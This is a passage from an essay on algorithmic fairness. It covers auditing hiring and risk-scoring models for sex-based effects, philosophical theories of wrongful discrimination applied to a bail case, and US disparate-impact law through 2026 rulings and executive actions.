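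These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and whether the bias was against Black men or in their favor depended on the test. A firm that uses a newer model can't assume that the model has the same biases or that it has none.

### Measuring how blind a system is

If the firm in the chess club example changed applicants' recorded sex, their scores would stay the same, because the model never uses it. Swapping "Anna" for "Andrew" on a CV would also have no effect if the model doesn't use names. But deleting the women's chess club from a CV would raise the score by 6.7 points. Such tests detect only the signals that someone thought to change, so the firm should also look for combinations of details that indicate sex. It can train a second model to predict applicants' sex from their CVs and see which details the predictions depend on. The first model could be using those details too, and changing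 them would show whether it does.

The test has to be large and resemble actual use, with the same instructions and the same share of applicants accepted. Suppose the firm interviews about half of its applicants and gives each version of the signal to a different set of CVs. It needs about 270 CVs in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point difference in interview rates, and about 9,800 to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Testing both versions on the same CVs usually requires fewer CVs. To compare redaction with an instruction to ignore sex, the firm should run both on the same real CVs and check how well each picks good workers.

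Even if changing a signal has a large effect on the score, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because chess players might be better at the job. To find out, the firm needs to know how men and women with the same score later perform, which means keeping a record of their sex. It also needs a measure of performance that the biased managers didn't produce, or it will repeat the mistake of the hospital program that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Since the firm sees only the work of people it hires, it would have to hire some applicants with low scores, ideally chosen at random, to learn whether it has been turning away chess players who would have done the job well.

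## Whether taking account of status wrongs anyone: answers from the philosophy of law

Tests like these can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not whether the difference wrongs anyone. Legal philosophers have several theories of what makes discrimination wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such moral theories, which philosophers test against ordinary intuitions, from theories of discrimination law, which they test against legal rules. If one of the moral theories implied that every use of status wrongs someone, it would establish a duty of blindness to status, which the argument about individuality could not do.

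A single case makes the theories easier to compare. Take 100 defendants with the same record, 80 men and 20 women, and suppose again that 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women will reoffend if released. A blind score gives everyone a risk of 37 percent, so a court that detains anyone with a risk of 30 percent or more jails all 100. A score that uses sex gives the men a risk of 40 percent and the women 25 percent, so the court releases the 20 women, 15 of whom will not reoffend. Daniel would not have reoffended either, but he stays in jail while Ruth, who has the same record, goes home. Daniel says the court has wronged him by using his sex.

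### Dworkin: treatment as an equal

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin separated two rights that people often confuse. The right to equal treatment is a right to the same share of something as everyone else, as when each citizen gets one vote. The right to treatment as an equal is a right to the same concern and respect from decision-makers as anyone else. For example, a parent with one dying child and one mildly ill child does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine. He thought that treatment as an equal was the basic right, and that people have a right to equal shares only of certain things.

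Dworkin used the distinction to compare two rejected law school applicants. The University of Texas turned away Heman Sweatt in 1946 because he was Black. The University of Washington turned away Marco DeFunis, who was white, in 1971, although his grades and test scores would have got him in if he had belonged to certain minorities. Neither man had a right to a place, but both had a right to have the school take their interests seriously. Dworkin thought that Texas could defend its policy only by counting other people's prejudice as a reason, while Washington could defend its own without doing so. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he rejected a rule that simply bans the use of categories such as race, and preferred one that bans decisions based on prejudice.

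On this theory the court can use sex without denying Daniel treatment as an equal. It would jail Ruth too if her risk were 30 percent, so it seems to give their liberty the same weight. But earlier in *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin wrote that jailing someone because of a prediction about a class of people is unjust, however accurate the prediction, because it denies him equal respect as an individual. With the blind score, the court still jails Daniel for what other people with his record have done. So he may have a good complaint against the court, but leaving out sex would not answer it.

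People on both sides can appeal to "equal concern and respect." Daniel could say that freedom before trial, like a vote, is something everyone is due an equal share of, and we cannot tell from Dworkin's distinction whether he is right.

### Hellman: demeaning people

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans any of them. She does not think prejudice, stereotypes or departures from merit explain the wrong. Stephen Kershnar's review, *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, gives her two conditions for demeaning someone: having power over them, and expressing that they are less worthy of concern and respect than others. What an act expresses depends on context and convention, so sorting people by a trait that marks a historically mistreated group is more likely to demean them. The intentions of the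 official doing the sorting and the feelings of the group do not determine whether it does.

The court has power over Daniel, and its score implies that men are more dangerous than women. But in a society where men have long held most positions of authority, this does not usually suggest that men are worth less, so Hellman's theory probably allows the score. The theory might not allow it if the score used race and Daniel were Black, because calling Black men dangerous is an old way of degrading them. The score could still demean Ruth if people took her release to mean that women are not fully responsible for what they do. English and American courts used to treat wives that way, presuming that a wife who committed certain crimes in her husband's presence had acted under his orders.

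Hellman does not think fairness generally requires designers to ignore status. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she complains that designers are kept from making algorithms as fair and accurate as they could be by a common belief that the law always forbids using protected traits.

Hellman's theory has more difficulty with new kinds of sorting. In Times Higher Education's *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, a reviewer imagines an admissions officer who favors applicants whose names begin with A because they tend to get A grades, and so rejects David and Denise. On her view, this would be too isolated to demean them. The reviewer objects that people readily invent such distinctions, which can quickly become cruel. The objection is especially serious for algorithms, which can sort people by patterns that nobody has noticed, let alone given a social meaning.

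Kershnar doubts that demeaning someone wrongs them if it violates no other right. He imagines a society in which Black men voluntarily tip their hats to white men, white men don't tip theirs in return, and nobody disapproves. He finds it hard to see whom this wrongs. Many people would say it wrongs the Black men, so the example may support Hellman's view more than it undermines it.

### Eidelson: disrespect for persons

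Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) looks at how a decision-maker deliberates. On his view, someone disrespects a person by failing to give proper weight to her autonomy or to her interests, which matter as much as anyone else's. The part about autonomy is his account of individuality. A prejudiced employer, for example, shows disrespect by giving some applicants' interests less weight than others'.

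If the court jails both men and women at a risk of 30 percent, it gives Daniel's freedom the same weight as Ruth's. If it jailed women only at 45 percent because the judges felt sorrier for them, it would give his freedom less weight, since a man with a risk of 35 percent would go to jail and a woman with the same risk would go home. So Eidelson's theory allows the court to use sex to estimate risk, as long as it also considers evidence of Daniel's own choices, such as years of steady work since his last offense.

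But a computer does not deliberate, so any disrespect must come from the people who designed or adopted the score. Suppose one court adopts it because it is accurate and another because the judges dislike men. Daniel spends the same time in jail either way. Eidelson can say that the second court wrongs him in a further way, and that bad effects can also make discrimination wrong. But then disrespect explains only part of Daniel's complaint, and probably not the part he cares about most.

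### Moreau: three wrongs

Sophia Moreau thinks that no single wrong explains every case of wrongful discrimination. *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman, 2020) summarizes her theory that discrimination can unfairly subordinate people, infringe deliberative freedoms they are entitled to, or deny them access to basic goods. Subordination gives a group a lower standing in society. Deliberative freedom is the freedom to decide how to live without always having to consider how others will react to a trait such as one's race. A basic good is something a person needs to be, and be seen as, an equal member of society. Safe drinking water is an example, and some indigenous reserves in Canada lack it while other communities have it.

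In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Moreau contrasts her approach with the view that discrimination is wrong because it classifies people by an irrelevant trait. On that view, a university that rejects a white student for his race wrongs him in the same way as one that rejects a Black student for hers, even if his social standing does not fall. She thinks this view loses the connection between discrimination and equality, the stated purpose of most discrimination laws.

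Using sex in the risk score does not lower men's standing. Liberty is surely a basic good, but Daniel would lose his under either score, while Ruth loses hers only under the blind one. Daniel's best argument concerns deliberative freedom, since a man with a record must live knowing that his sex will count against him if the police arrest him again. But the blind score puts a similar burden on a woman with a record, who must live knowing that men's behavior will count against her. Moreau's theory therefore seems to favor using sex.

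In *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, Andrea Sangiovanni argues that deliberative freedom is not a separate ground for objecting to discrimination, and that Moreau never explains when and why subordination is wrong. Having three wrongs can also require weighing one against another, as when a policy protects women's access to a basic good but reduces men's deliberative freedom.

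### Lippert-Rasmussen: harm

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been. On his account, harm to people who are already badly off counts for more.

With a threshold of 30 percent, the court accepts at most 3.3 detentions for each reoffender it stops. Jailing the 80 men stops 32 reoffenders, or one for every 2.5 detentions, but jailing the 20 women stops only 5, or one for every 4, which exceeds that limit. This doesn't show under the blind score, which groups all 100 people together, because jailing them all stops 37 reoffenders, or one for every 2.7 detentions. So by the court's own standard, releasing the women does less harm than jailing them, and it leaves Daniel no worse off.

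Daniel could reply that he is worse off than he would be if the court judged him as it judges Ruth. A harm theory needs a baseline, and its conclusion depends heavily on which one we choose. The theory also has trouble with discrimination that does no harm. Suppose an airline clerk refuses to let a woman board because she is Black, and the plane crashes. She is much better off, but most people would say the clerk wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that turning passengers away because of their race usually does harm, but that does not explain why the clerk wronged this woman.

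None of these five theories implies a general duty of blindness, though all of them can imply that particular uses of status are wrong. Most also give reasons to distinguish a score that leads to more Black defendants being jailed from one that leads to more men being jailed. A defender of blindness may object that this makes Daniel's complaint depend partly on how society has treated other men, and that his claim should not be weaker because men have generally done well if he has not. Defenders of the theories based on social standing can answer that people have standing as members of groups. That explains why racial classification can be worse than sorting by sex, but it does not show that someone in Daniel's position has no complaint.

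### Rawls's veil of ignorance

John Rawls's veil of ignorance resembles Lady Justice's blindfold and so might seem to support a duty of blindness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their class, wealth, talents or idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* includes race and gender among the facts the veil hides. Because people behind the veil don't know which position they will occupy, they cannot choose principles to favor themselves.

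Rawls then lifts the veil in stages as people turn the principles into a constitution, laws and individual decisions. The stages are a way of reasoning about justice, not a description of how governments work.

| Stage | What people do | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | Choose principles of justice | General truths about people and societies, but no particulars about themselves or their own society |
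| Constitutional convention | Choose a constitution | Also their society's resources, economy and political culture |
| Legislature | Choose laws and policies | The full range of general social and economic facts, but nothing about their own position |
| Application to cases | Judges and officials apply the rules, and citizens follow them | All the facts |

Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance for judges at the last stage, where "everyone has complete access to all the facts." People have already chosen the rules by then, and the rules apply to individuals because of their characteristics and circumstances, so a judge needs to know what those are.

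The veil hides the choosers' own positions from them, while the blindfold hides the parties from a judge who is supposed to have no stake in the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the purpose of the veil by comparing Rawls with John Locke, whose social contract allowed people to know their own race, sex and wealth. Poor people and women might then agree to give up political rights in exchange for the benefits of government, leaving power to a small class of white male property owners. The veil prevents the powerful from using their position to get such a bargain. But a fair employment contract may depend on knowing the applicant's skills and experience, so which facts people should ignore depends on the purpose of the agreement. Von Platz (2017), in *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, says that Rawls designed his veil only to find the best conception of justice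 for a democratic society, and that using it for other questions is a mistake.

We can still ask what Rawls's legislators would decide about the risk score. They know that women reoffend less than men with the same record, but they don't know their own sex. Considering only detention, they would prefer the score that uses sex, because it frees them if they are women and makes no difference if they are men. They would also have to consider the risk of being the victim of a released woman, and whether official sorting by sex damages people's self-respect, whose social basis Rawls counts among the things everyone needs. That last concern might support a good argument for blindness, but the argument would depend on the effects of sorting rather than on the veil of ignorance.

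A defender of blindness could also cite the first of Rawls's two principles, which gives everyone the same basic liberties. Rawls writes that liberty is unequal when one class of people has more of it than another. Daniel can say that this describes his case exactly. Ruth can answer that jailing people at a 30 percent risk gives both sexes the same liberty, and that using the blind score breaks this rule by jailing her at 25 percent. So the principle does not help until we decide whether people with the same record or people with the same risk must have equal liberty.

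Rawls's second principle includes fair equality of opportunity, which requires more than blindness. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, illustrate this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's imaginary society, in which anyone may compete to become a warrior but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Even if the contest is blind, Rawls's principle would require that equally talented and motivated children have the same chance to develop their abilities. Arif Khan and colleagues add that even a contest meant only to reward qualifications should measure them equally well in every group. The blind risk score would fail a similar test because it overstates the women's risk.

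Rawls's reasoning could support hiding status from real decision-makers in one way. He excludes information at the earlier stages if it is likely to cause bias, and he defines an impartial person as someone whose situation and character allow him to apply the principles without prejudice. Many real judges and recruiters do not meet that definition, and hiding a person's status from them serves the same purpose as the veil of ignorance. But this is the practical argument for blindness, and it applies only where knowing status makes decisions worse.

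### Whether rules for a just society bind an unjust one

Rawls worked out his principles mainly by imagining a society in which nearly everyone does what justice requires. Philosophers call this ideal theory. In non-ideal theory, they start with actual injustices and ask what to do about them. The distinction explains how Wasserstrom could hope for a society that ignores race and still defend preferential treatment in his own.

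Charles Mills thought that ideal theory had led philosophers to neglect racism. In "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005), he accepted that every theory leaves out details, but objected to leaving out oppression, which shapes the society the theory is supposed to help. In *Black Rights/White Wrongs* (2017), he tried to adapt Rawls's method by letting people behind the veil of ignorance know that their society had a history of white supremacy and that they might turn out to be Black. Mills expected them to choose principles that correct for that history. If he is right, people who don't know their own race might still choose laws that take account of race.

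In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton give color-blindness as an example of how ideal theory can mislead. If a just society ignores race, every policy that uses race looks like a departure from justice, and ending it looks like progress. But we cannot learn from this ideal what caused the existing inequalities or whether ending those policies would reduce them. Nor can an employer learn from it what to do when schools and other employers have failed in their duties. Fazelpour and Lipton follow Elizabeth Anderson in treating ideals as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, which people should revise if they do not work.

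They apply the same criticism to mathematical tests of fairness, most of which compare groups. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files treats all groups alike and would satisfy the equation for blindness. But he wrongs the prisoners who deserved parole, regardless of how he treats the others.

Injustice can also affect which cases count as alike under the like-cases principle. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) describe a mortgage lender that accurately predicts who will repay and treats applicants with the same credit risk alike. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her career because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple whose neighborhood has poor schools and a polluting highway because of past discrimination. Another applicant has the same risk but has not suffered such injustice. Zimmermann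 and Lee-Stronach argue that treating them all alike is procedurally unjust, because their cases differ when injustice explains some applicants' risk and not others'.

This is a strong objection to the claim that blindness automatically treats like cases alike, but what the lender should do is less clear. If the single mother cannot repay a loan, she could lose the house and end up worse off. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say changing laws and institutions may be better than changing the algorithm, and they ask decision-makers to gather more information and think carefully before acting on a score. Their argument gives the lender a reason to look at why her risk is high, but not always a reason to approve her loan.

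A serious reply from defenders of blindness is that exceptions for unjust conditions may never end. No society is perfectly just, so someone can always find a reason for another exception, and politicians and organizations that benefit from an exception have an incentive to keep it. India's 1950 constitution reserved legislative seats for members of historically oppressed castes and tribes for ten years. Parliament has extended the arrangement every decade, most recently until 2030.

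The extensions show that an expiry date in a law is a weak safeguard, though not that the policy was wrong, because caste disadvantage has lasted too. It would be better to state in advance what the policy should achieve and have someone who does not benefit from it check the results. If the policy failed to reduce the inequality, its supporters would have to explain why continuing it would work better.

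This is less of a problem for the risk score. If men and women with the same record began reoffending at the same rate, a model retrained on good new data would give them the same score, and Daniel's sex would stop counting against him. A fixed bonus for women would remain. The case for using sex in the score also does not depend on past injustice, since women might reoffend less than men even in a just society. So the argument about ideal theory cannot settle Daniel's complaint, and someone who thinks a just society would ignore sex in such decisions still has to explain why.

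### Equal risk of wrongful conviction

A principle for criminal trials comes closer to supporting Daniel, though it sometimes requires courts to use status. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) argues that nobody should face a higher risk of a mistaken verdict because of a protected or socially important characteristic. Equal rates of wrongful conviction across groups don't show that a court meets this standard. Suppose a biased jury convicts 10 of 100 innocent white defendants and 20 of 100 innocent Black defendants when the evidence is equally strong. If prosecutors also bring 100 innocent Black people to trial on almost no evidence, and the jury acquits them all, the rate for Black defendants falls to 20 in 200. That matches the 10 percent rate for white defendants, but the jury is as biased as before.

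Di Bello and colleagues therefore state their principle in terms of causes. Write r(a) for an innocent defendant's risk of conviction if the defendant's group were a:

r(a) = P(C = 1 | do[A = a], do[Y = 0]).

Here C = 1 means a conviction, A is the defendant's group (0 or 1), and Y = 0 means the defendant is innocent. "Do" means setting a fact in a causal model and working out what follows, instead of looking at people for whom it happens to be true. The principle requires r(0) = r(1), so changing an innocent person's group must not change their risk of conviction.

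This rules out some accurate evidence. A man on trial for sexual battery may have grown up in a violent home, which studies link to such crimes. If poverty or discrimination makes children in some groups more likely to see violence, using that upbringing as evidence exposes innocent members of those groups to a higher risk of conviction. But a witness may say that the attacker was a Black man. Race matters there only because it links a suspect to this particular crime, just as shoe size does when the attacker left a footprint.

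The principle requires courts to consider race when race affects how often innocent people face a certain kind of evidence. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that, because of segregation, innocent Black people may live closer to high-crime areas, so witnesses will more often see them near crime scenes. They propose that the same eyewitness testimony should count for less against a Black defendant, rather than that such testimony be banned, which would be absurd.

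Suppose witnesses place 80 percent of guilty people near the scene, along with 2 percent of innocent Black defendants and 1 percent of innocent white ones. The testimony then multiplies the odds of guilt by 40 for a Black defendant (80 divided by 2) and by 80 for a white one, so a juror who cared only about accuracy would also give it less weight against a Black defendant. If juries convicted on the testimony alone, innocent Black defendants would face twice the risk of wrongful conviction. If juries also required further evidence against Black defendants, of a kind that half of the innocent ones happened to face, the risks would be equal. But some guilty people would then go free, including some whose victims live in the same neighborhoods.

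Di Bello and colleagues leave open whether the principle applies outside trials. At a bail hearing, the nearest equivalent of an innocent defendant is someone who would not reoffend. With the blind score, Daniel and Ruth both go to jail, so sex makes no difference to their risk of mistaken detention. With the score that uses sex, only Daniel does. If we extend the principle to bail hearings, it therefore favors the blind score. But using that score equalizes the risk by jailing 15 women who would not reoffend, without freeing any men. This seems a good reason not to extend the principle without changing it.

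Even in trials, someone has to choose which characteristics the principle covers, and Di Bello and colleagues say the choice depends on values and policy. They also acknowledge Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to treating race and sex as separate causes. They suggest a model could instead represent a group by the strength of the connections among other facts, but leave the details for later work.

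### Which disagreements are about facts

We can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by supposing that everyone agrees on all the facts about Daniel and Ruth, and asking who would still disagree. Some people who oppose taking sex into account would stop arguing, because evidence could change their minds. Some of them might doubt that women reoffend less than men with the same record, or think that better information about each defendant would make sex unnecessary. Others might expect judges to abuse the power to consider sex, or the public to see the score as an insult. The dispute between ideal and non-ideal theorists is also partly factual, because it depends on whether ignoring status would reduce existing inequalities or help them last.

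Other people would still disagree about whether the court had wronged Daniel. Some would compare him with Ruth and conclude that it had, while others would compare his treatment with what would have happened to him under the blind score and conclude that it had not. People could also disagree about how many unnecessary detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, and about whether a group's history affects what its members can claim as individuals. Hellman's theory involves both factual and moral disagreement, since research can help show what people take a classification to express, but not whether expressing it wrongs anyone. Someone who thinks that Daniel should not lose his freedom partly because of his sex, even though he would lose it anyway, need not be mistaken about reoffending rates. But that person would have to decide whether acting on this belief justifies keeping 15 women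 in jail who would not reoffend.

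## What the law allows: blind rules, unequal results and the data to check them

Courts have decided complaints much like Daniel's. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state defended the rule with figures showing that police had arrested about 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women that age. In Craig v. Boren (1976), the US Supreme Court struck the rule down because a 2 percent arrest rate was far too weak a reason to treat every young man as a likely drunk driver. The Court did not rule out all use of sex to predict behavior, and in Loomis the Wisconsin court later accepted a risk score that used sex as a factor.

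The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies only to governments, and its strictness depends on the characteristic they use to sort people. A government that sorts by race must pass "strict scrutiny" by showing that it has a compelling reason and that its use of race is closely fitted to that reason. The test for sorting by sex is somewhat easier to pass, and the test for sorting by age or disability is much easier. Private employers and lenders are instead subject to statutes, which can restrict a designer's choices more than the Constitution does.

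### Two duties that can conflict

Title VII forbids disparate treatment even when the statistics behind it are accurate. The Los Angeles water and power department used to make female employees pay about 15 percent more into their pensions than men, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this was illegal, since many women would not outlive the average man. In 1991 Congress also barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The call center's lower typing minimum for women would break that rule, and separate thresholds for a hiring model's scores probably would too. Taken alone, these rules would lead a designer to leave protected status out of the model.

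The part on disparate impact gives the firm a reason to look at protected status. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt.

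Suppose again that the call center's question about gaps in work history screens out 40 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 men. Women pass at 60 percent and men at 90 percent, so the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of a disparate impact. The firm can calculate the ratio only if someone records applicants' sex and counts how many women and men pass. It can keep those records from its recruiters, so the two duties need not conflict until the firm acts on the result.

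The Supreme Court dealt with an employer in that position in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. Among candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters. Under the city's rules, only the ten highest scorers could fill the eight vacancies, and all ten were white. The city discarded the results because it feared that it would lose a disparate-impact suit if it used them. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

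The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had discarded the results because of race, which Title VII allows only if the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In the opinions excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the justices also argued closely over the exam. The written part counted for 60 percent because the firefighters' union had negotiated that figure. If it had counted for 30 percent, the city could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy presumed that the union and the city had a rational reason for the weighting. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the city had apparently never asked whether the weighting identified the best officers, and that written tests measure leadership badly.

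According to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, lawyers had generally believed that the Constitution forbade only disparate treatment and left Congress free to legislate against disparate impact. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by no other justice, questioned whether Congress had that freedom. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so, and that a law penalizing unequal results pushes employers to consider race in their decisions. He thought the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional, and he predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

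### The move toward blindness

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Court ended the practice of giving some weight to an applicant's race in university admissions. Admissions officers may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as the Wisconsin Legislature's *Developments in Constitutional Law* explains. A college can therefore credit an applicant for the determination she showed in facing racism, but not for her race. Chief Justice John Roberts warned colleges not to use essays to restore the system the Court had just forbidden.

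In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A president can tell federal agencies which cases to bring, though he can't repeal Title VII. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate-impact theory.

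In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive its funding. That change matters more than a shift in enforcement under Title VII, because a worker who loses a job over an employer's test can still sue under Title VII whether or not the government enforces it. The funding rules rested on a different statute, Title VI. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private people cannot sue to enforce them, so once an agency withdraws such a rule, nobody can enforce it.

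*Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026, extended the argument to voting law. One of Louisiana's six congressional districts had a Black majority. A federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting rules that result in people losing political opportunity because of race. The state drew a second majority-Black district, and a group of other voters sued. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the new map was unconstitutional because Section 2 had never required it.

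Justice Samuel Alito's opinion limits Section 2 to cases where the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. He reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination in voting, and that Congress cannot enforce a right by changing what the right is. Challengers must now draw an alternative map without using race, and the map must meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive would be "nearly impossible", because a state need only say that it was seeking partisan advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) notes that some states quickly considered or enacted maps with fewer majority-minority districts.

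### The opinion on hiring rules

Six weeks later the Justice Department applied similar reasoning to employment. The EEOC's chair had asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, the office concluded that the approach was unconstitutional.

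The argument starts from Scalia's. Nearly every hiring practice has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who is liable for unequal effects has a strong incentive to hire by race until the numbers look safe. On the office's view, a government that creates this pressure is discriminating indirectly. It concludes that disparate-impact law can survive only as a way to "smoke out" employers who probably discriminated on purpose, and it proposes limits on each step of a lawsuit:

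1. The worker must prove that the particular practice, and not something outside the employer's control, caused the disparity.
2. The employer need show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diplomas count as job-related unless the worker shows otherwise.
3. The worker must identify an alternative that has less unequal results and works equally well, taking cost into account.

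The office's list of practices that it presumes to be job-related also includes blind auditions. Hiding status is itself a hiring practice, and it may help one group and hurt another, as it did in the French trial of anonymous CVs.

Under the opinion, workers may still use statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated intentionally. White and male workers may bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as anyone else. The office does not address age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute. That exception applies to Mobley v. Workday, one of the best-known American lawsuits over hiring software. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed applicants over 40 to join together in claiming that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged them.

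The office's best-sounding authority, a Supreme Court quotation near the start of its opinion, is weaker than it looks. The office quotes the Court on resolving the tension between disparate-impact claims under Title VII and "our color-blind Constitution", but the Court was describing vote-dilution claims under the Voting Rights Act. The office inserted disparate impact and Title VII in square brackets. The quotation comes from *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an unsigned order of June 2 that let Alabama use a disputed congressional map while its appeal continued. The order is easy to confuse with the Court's 2023 ruling against Alabama in a case of the same name, and with a May 11, 2026 order in the same litigation that canceled injunctions against the map (Supreme Court, 2026). The June order shows that a majority of the justices now describe the Constitution as colorblind, but the Court did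 not decide anything about employment in it.

On June 30 the EEOC withdrew its almost forty-year-old guidance on when employers could adopt voluntary affirmative-action plans. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), written by lawyers who advise employers, notes that two Supreme Court decisions allowing some of these plans remain in force.

### The critics' answer

In a July 1 reply summarized by Husch Blackwell, a group of former EEOC officials deny that Title VII was ever only about motives, because since 1964 it has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) adds that the law has never made a disparity illegal by itself. An employer can keep a practice if there is a good reason for it.

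The text of the statute supports the critics on two further points. Under Title VII, workers win if the employer either fails to justify the practice or refuses a better alternative. The office requires an alternative in every case, which in effect replaces "or" with "and". In Griggs, the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's diploma requirement and intelligence test, both of which the office would presume to be job-related. Congress wrote in 1991 that it was restoring the idea of business necessity from Griggs, so it is hard to believe it meant a standard under which Duke Power would probably have won.

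The constitutional question is closer. Critics say Callais doesn't apply because it concerned voting, and they are right about part of its reasoning. Alito relied on the limits of Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, whereas Congress can regulate private employers under its power over interstate commerce. But Scalia's argument depends on a factual claim, that the threat of liability makes employers hire by race, and not on which power Congress used. The former officials object that the office cites no evidence for this claim. Ricci gives it some support, since New Haven did discard test results because of race. But one city's reaction doesn't show how employers usually respond, and many could replace a bad test with a better one.

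An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and workers and states can still sue. The more immediate effect may be on whether employers count their hiring results by race. Counting creates a record that either side could use against the firm, but without it the firm can't discover that its software is turning away good applicants. The former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that lead employers to check automated hiring tools.

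### Neutral rules chosen for their racial effects

New Haven could have avoided its dilemma by choosing different weights before anyone took the exam. Kennedy wrote in Ricci that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In Parents Involved, he had said that school boards could consider the racial makeup of neighborhoods when deciding where to build schools, as long as they did not sort individual pupils by race. A rule designed this way is blind, since f(x,0) = f(x,1), but its designers are not race-indifferent in Loury's sense.

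The Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026 to hear a case about such a rule. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Montgomery County, Maryland, admits children to four selective middle schools. Pupils qualify for a lottery by test scores, but those from more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the affluent schools, and their share of places fell after the county began considering each school's poverty level. A group of parents say the county meant to increase the number of Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans, while the county calls its system "a colorblind lottery".

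Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils still did well compared with their share of applicants. Suppose they made up 30 percent of applicants, and a new policy cut their share of places from 50 percent to 35. Their share would have fallen by almost a third, but the courts' comparison would show no harm because 35 is more than 30. The justices will decide whether people who claim a neutral policy targeted them must prove it harmed their group disproportionately. The parents object that the present benchmark lets a government set a racial target, hit it and never face questions about its intent.

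That objection seems right. If officials chose a policy in order to keep some Asian American children out, those children have a complaint however many others in their group were admitted, just as a qualified woman has one if a firm rejects her for her sex while hiring many other women. But a ruling for the parents on this point would not settle whether wanting more Black and Latino pupils is an intent to discriminate against anyone. In Feeney, the case about preferences for veterans, the Court said that discriminatory intent requires officials to have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A board acts in spite of the harm if it wants to reach able children in poor schools and accepts that other groups' shares will fall. It is harder to defend adjusting the cut-offs until the board reaches a racial target, because places are limited and raising one group's share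 lowers another's.

Hellman argued in "Diversity by Facially Neutral Means" (2024) that the Constitution allows public bodies to seek racial diversity through rules that don't classify anyone by race. The strongest argument for this view is that the alternative would reach very far. Texas's top-tenth plan, a new bus route to a segregated neighborhood and a decision to recruit at more high schools can all have a racial aim. If that aim made them suspect, officials could lawfully do these things only by not thinking about one of their main effects. But Oklahoma's exemption from its literacy test didn't mention race either, and few people want courts to ignore why the state adopted it. A judge who allows measures like Texas's and forbids those like Oklahoma's must distinguish opening opportunities from closing them, which is easier under antisubordination than under anticlassification.

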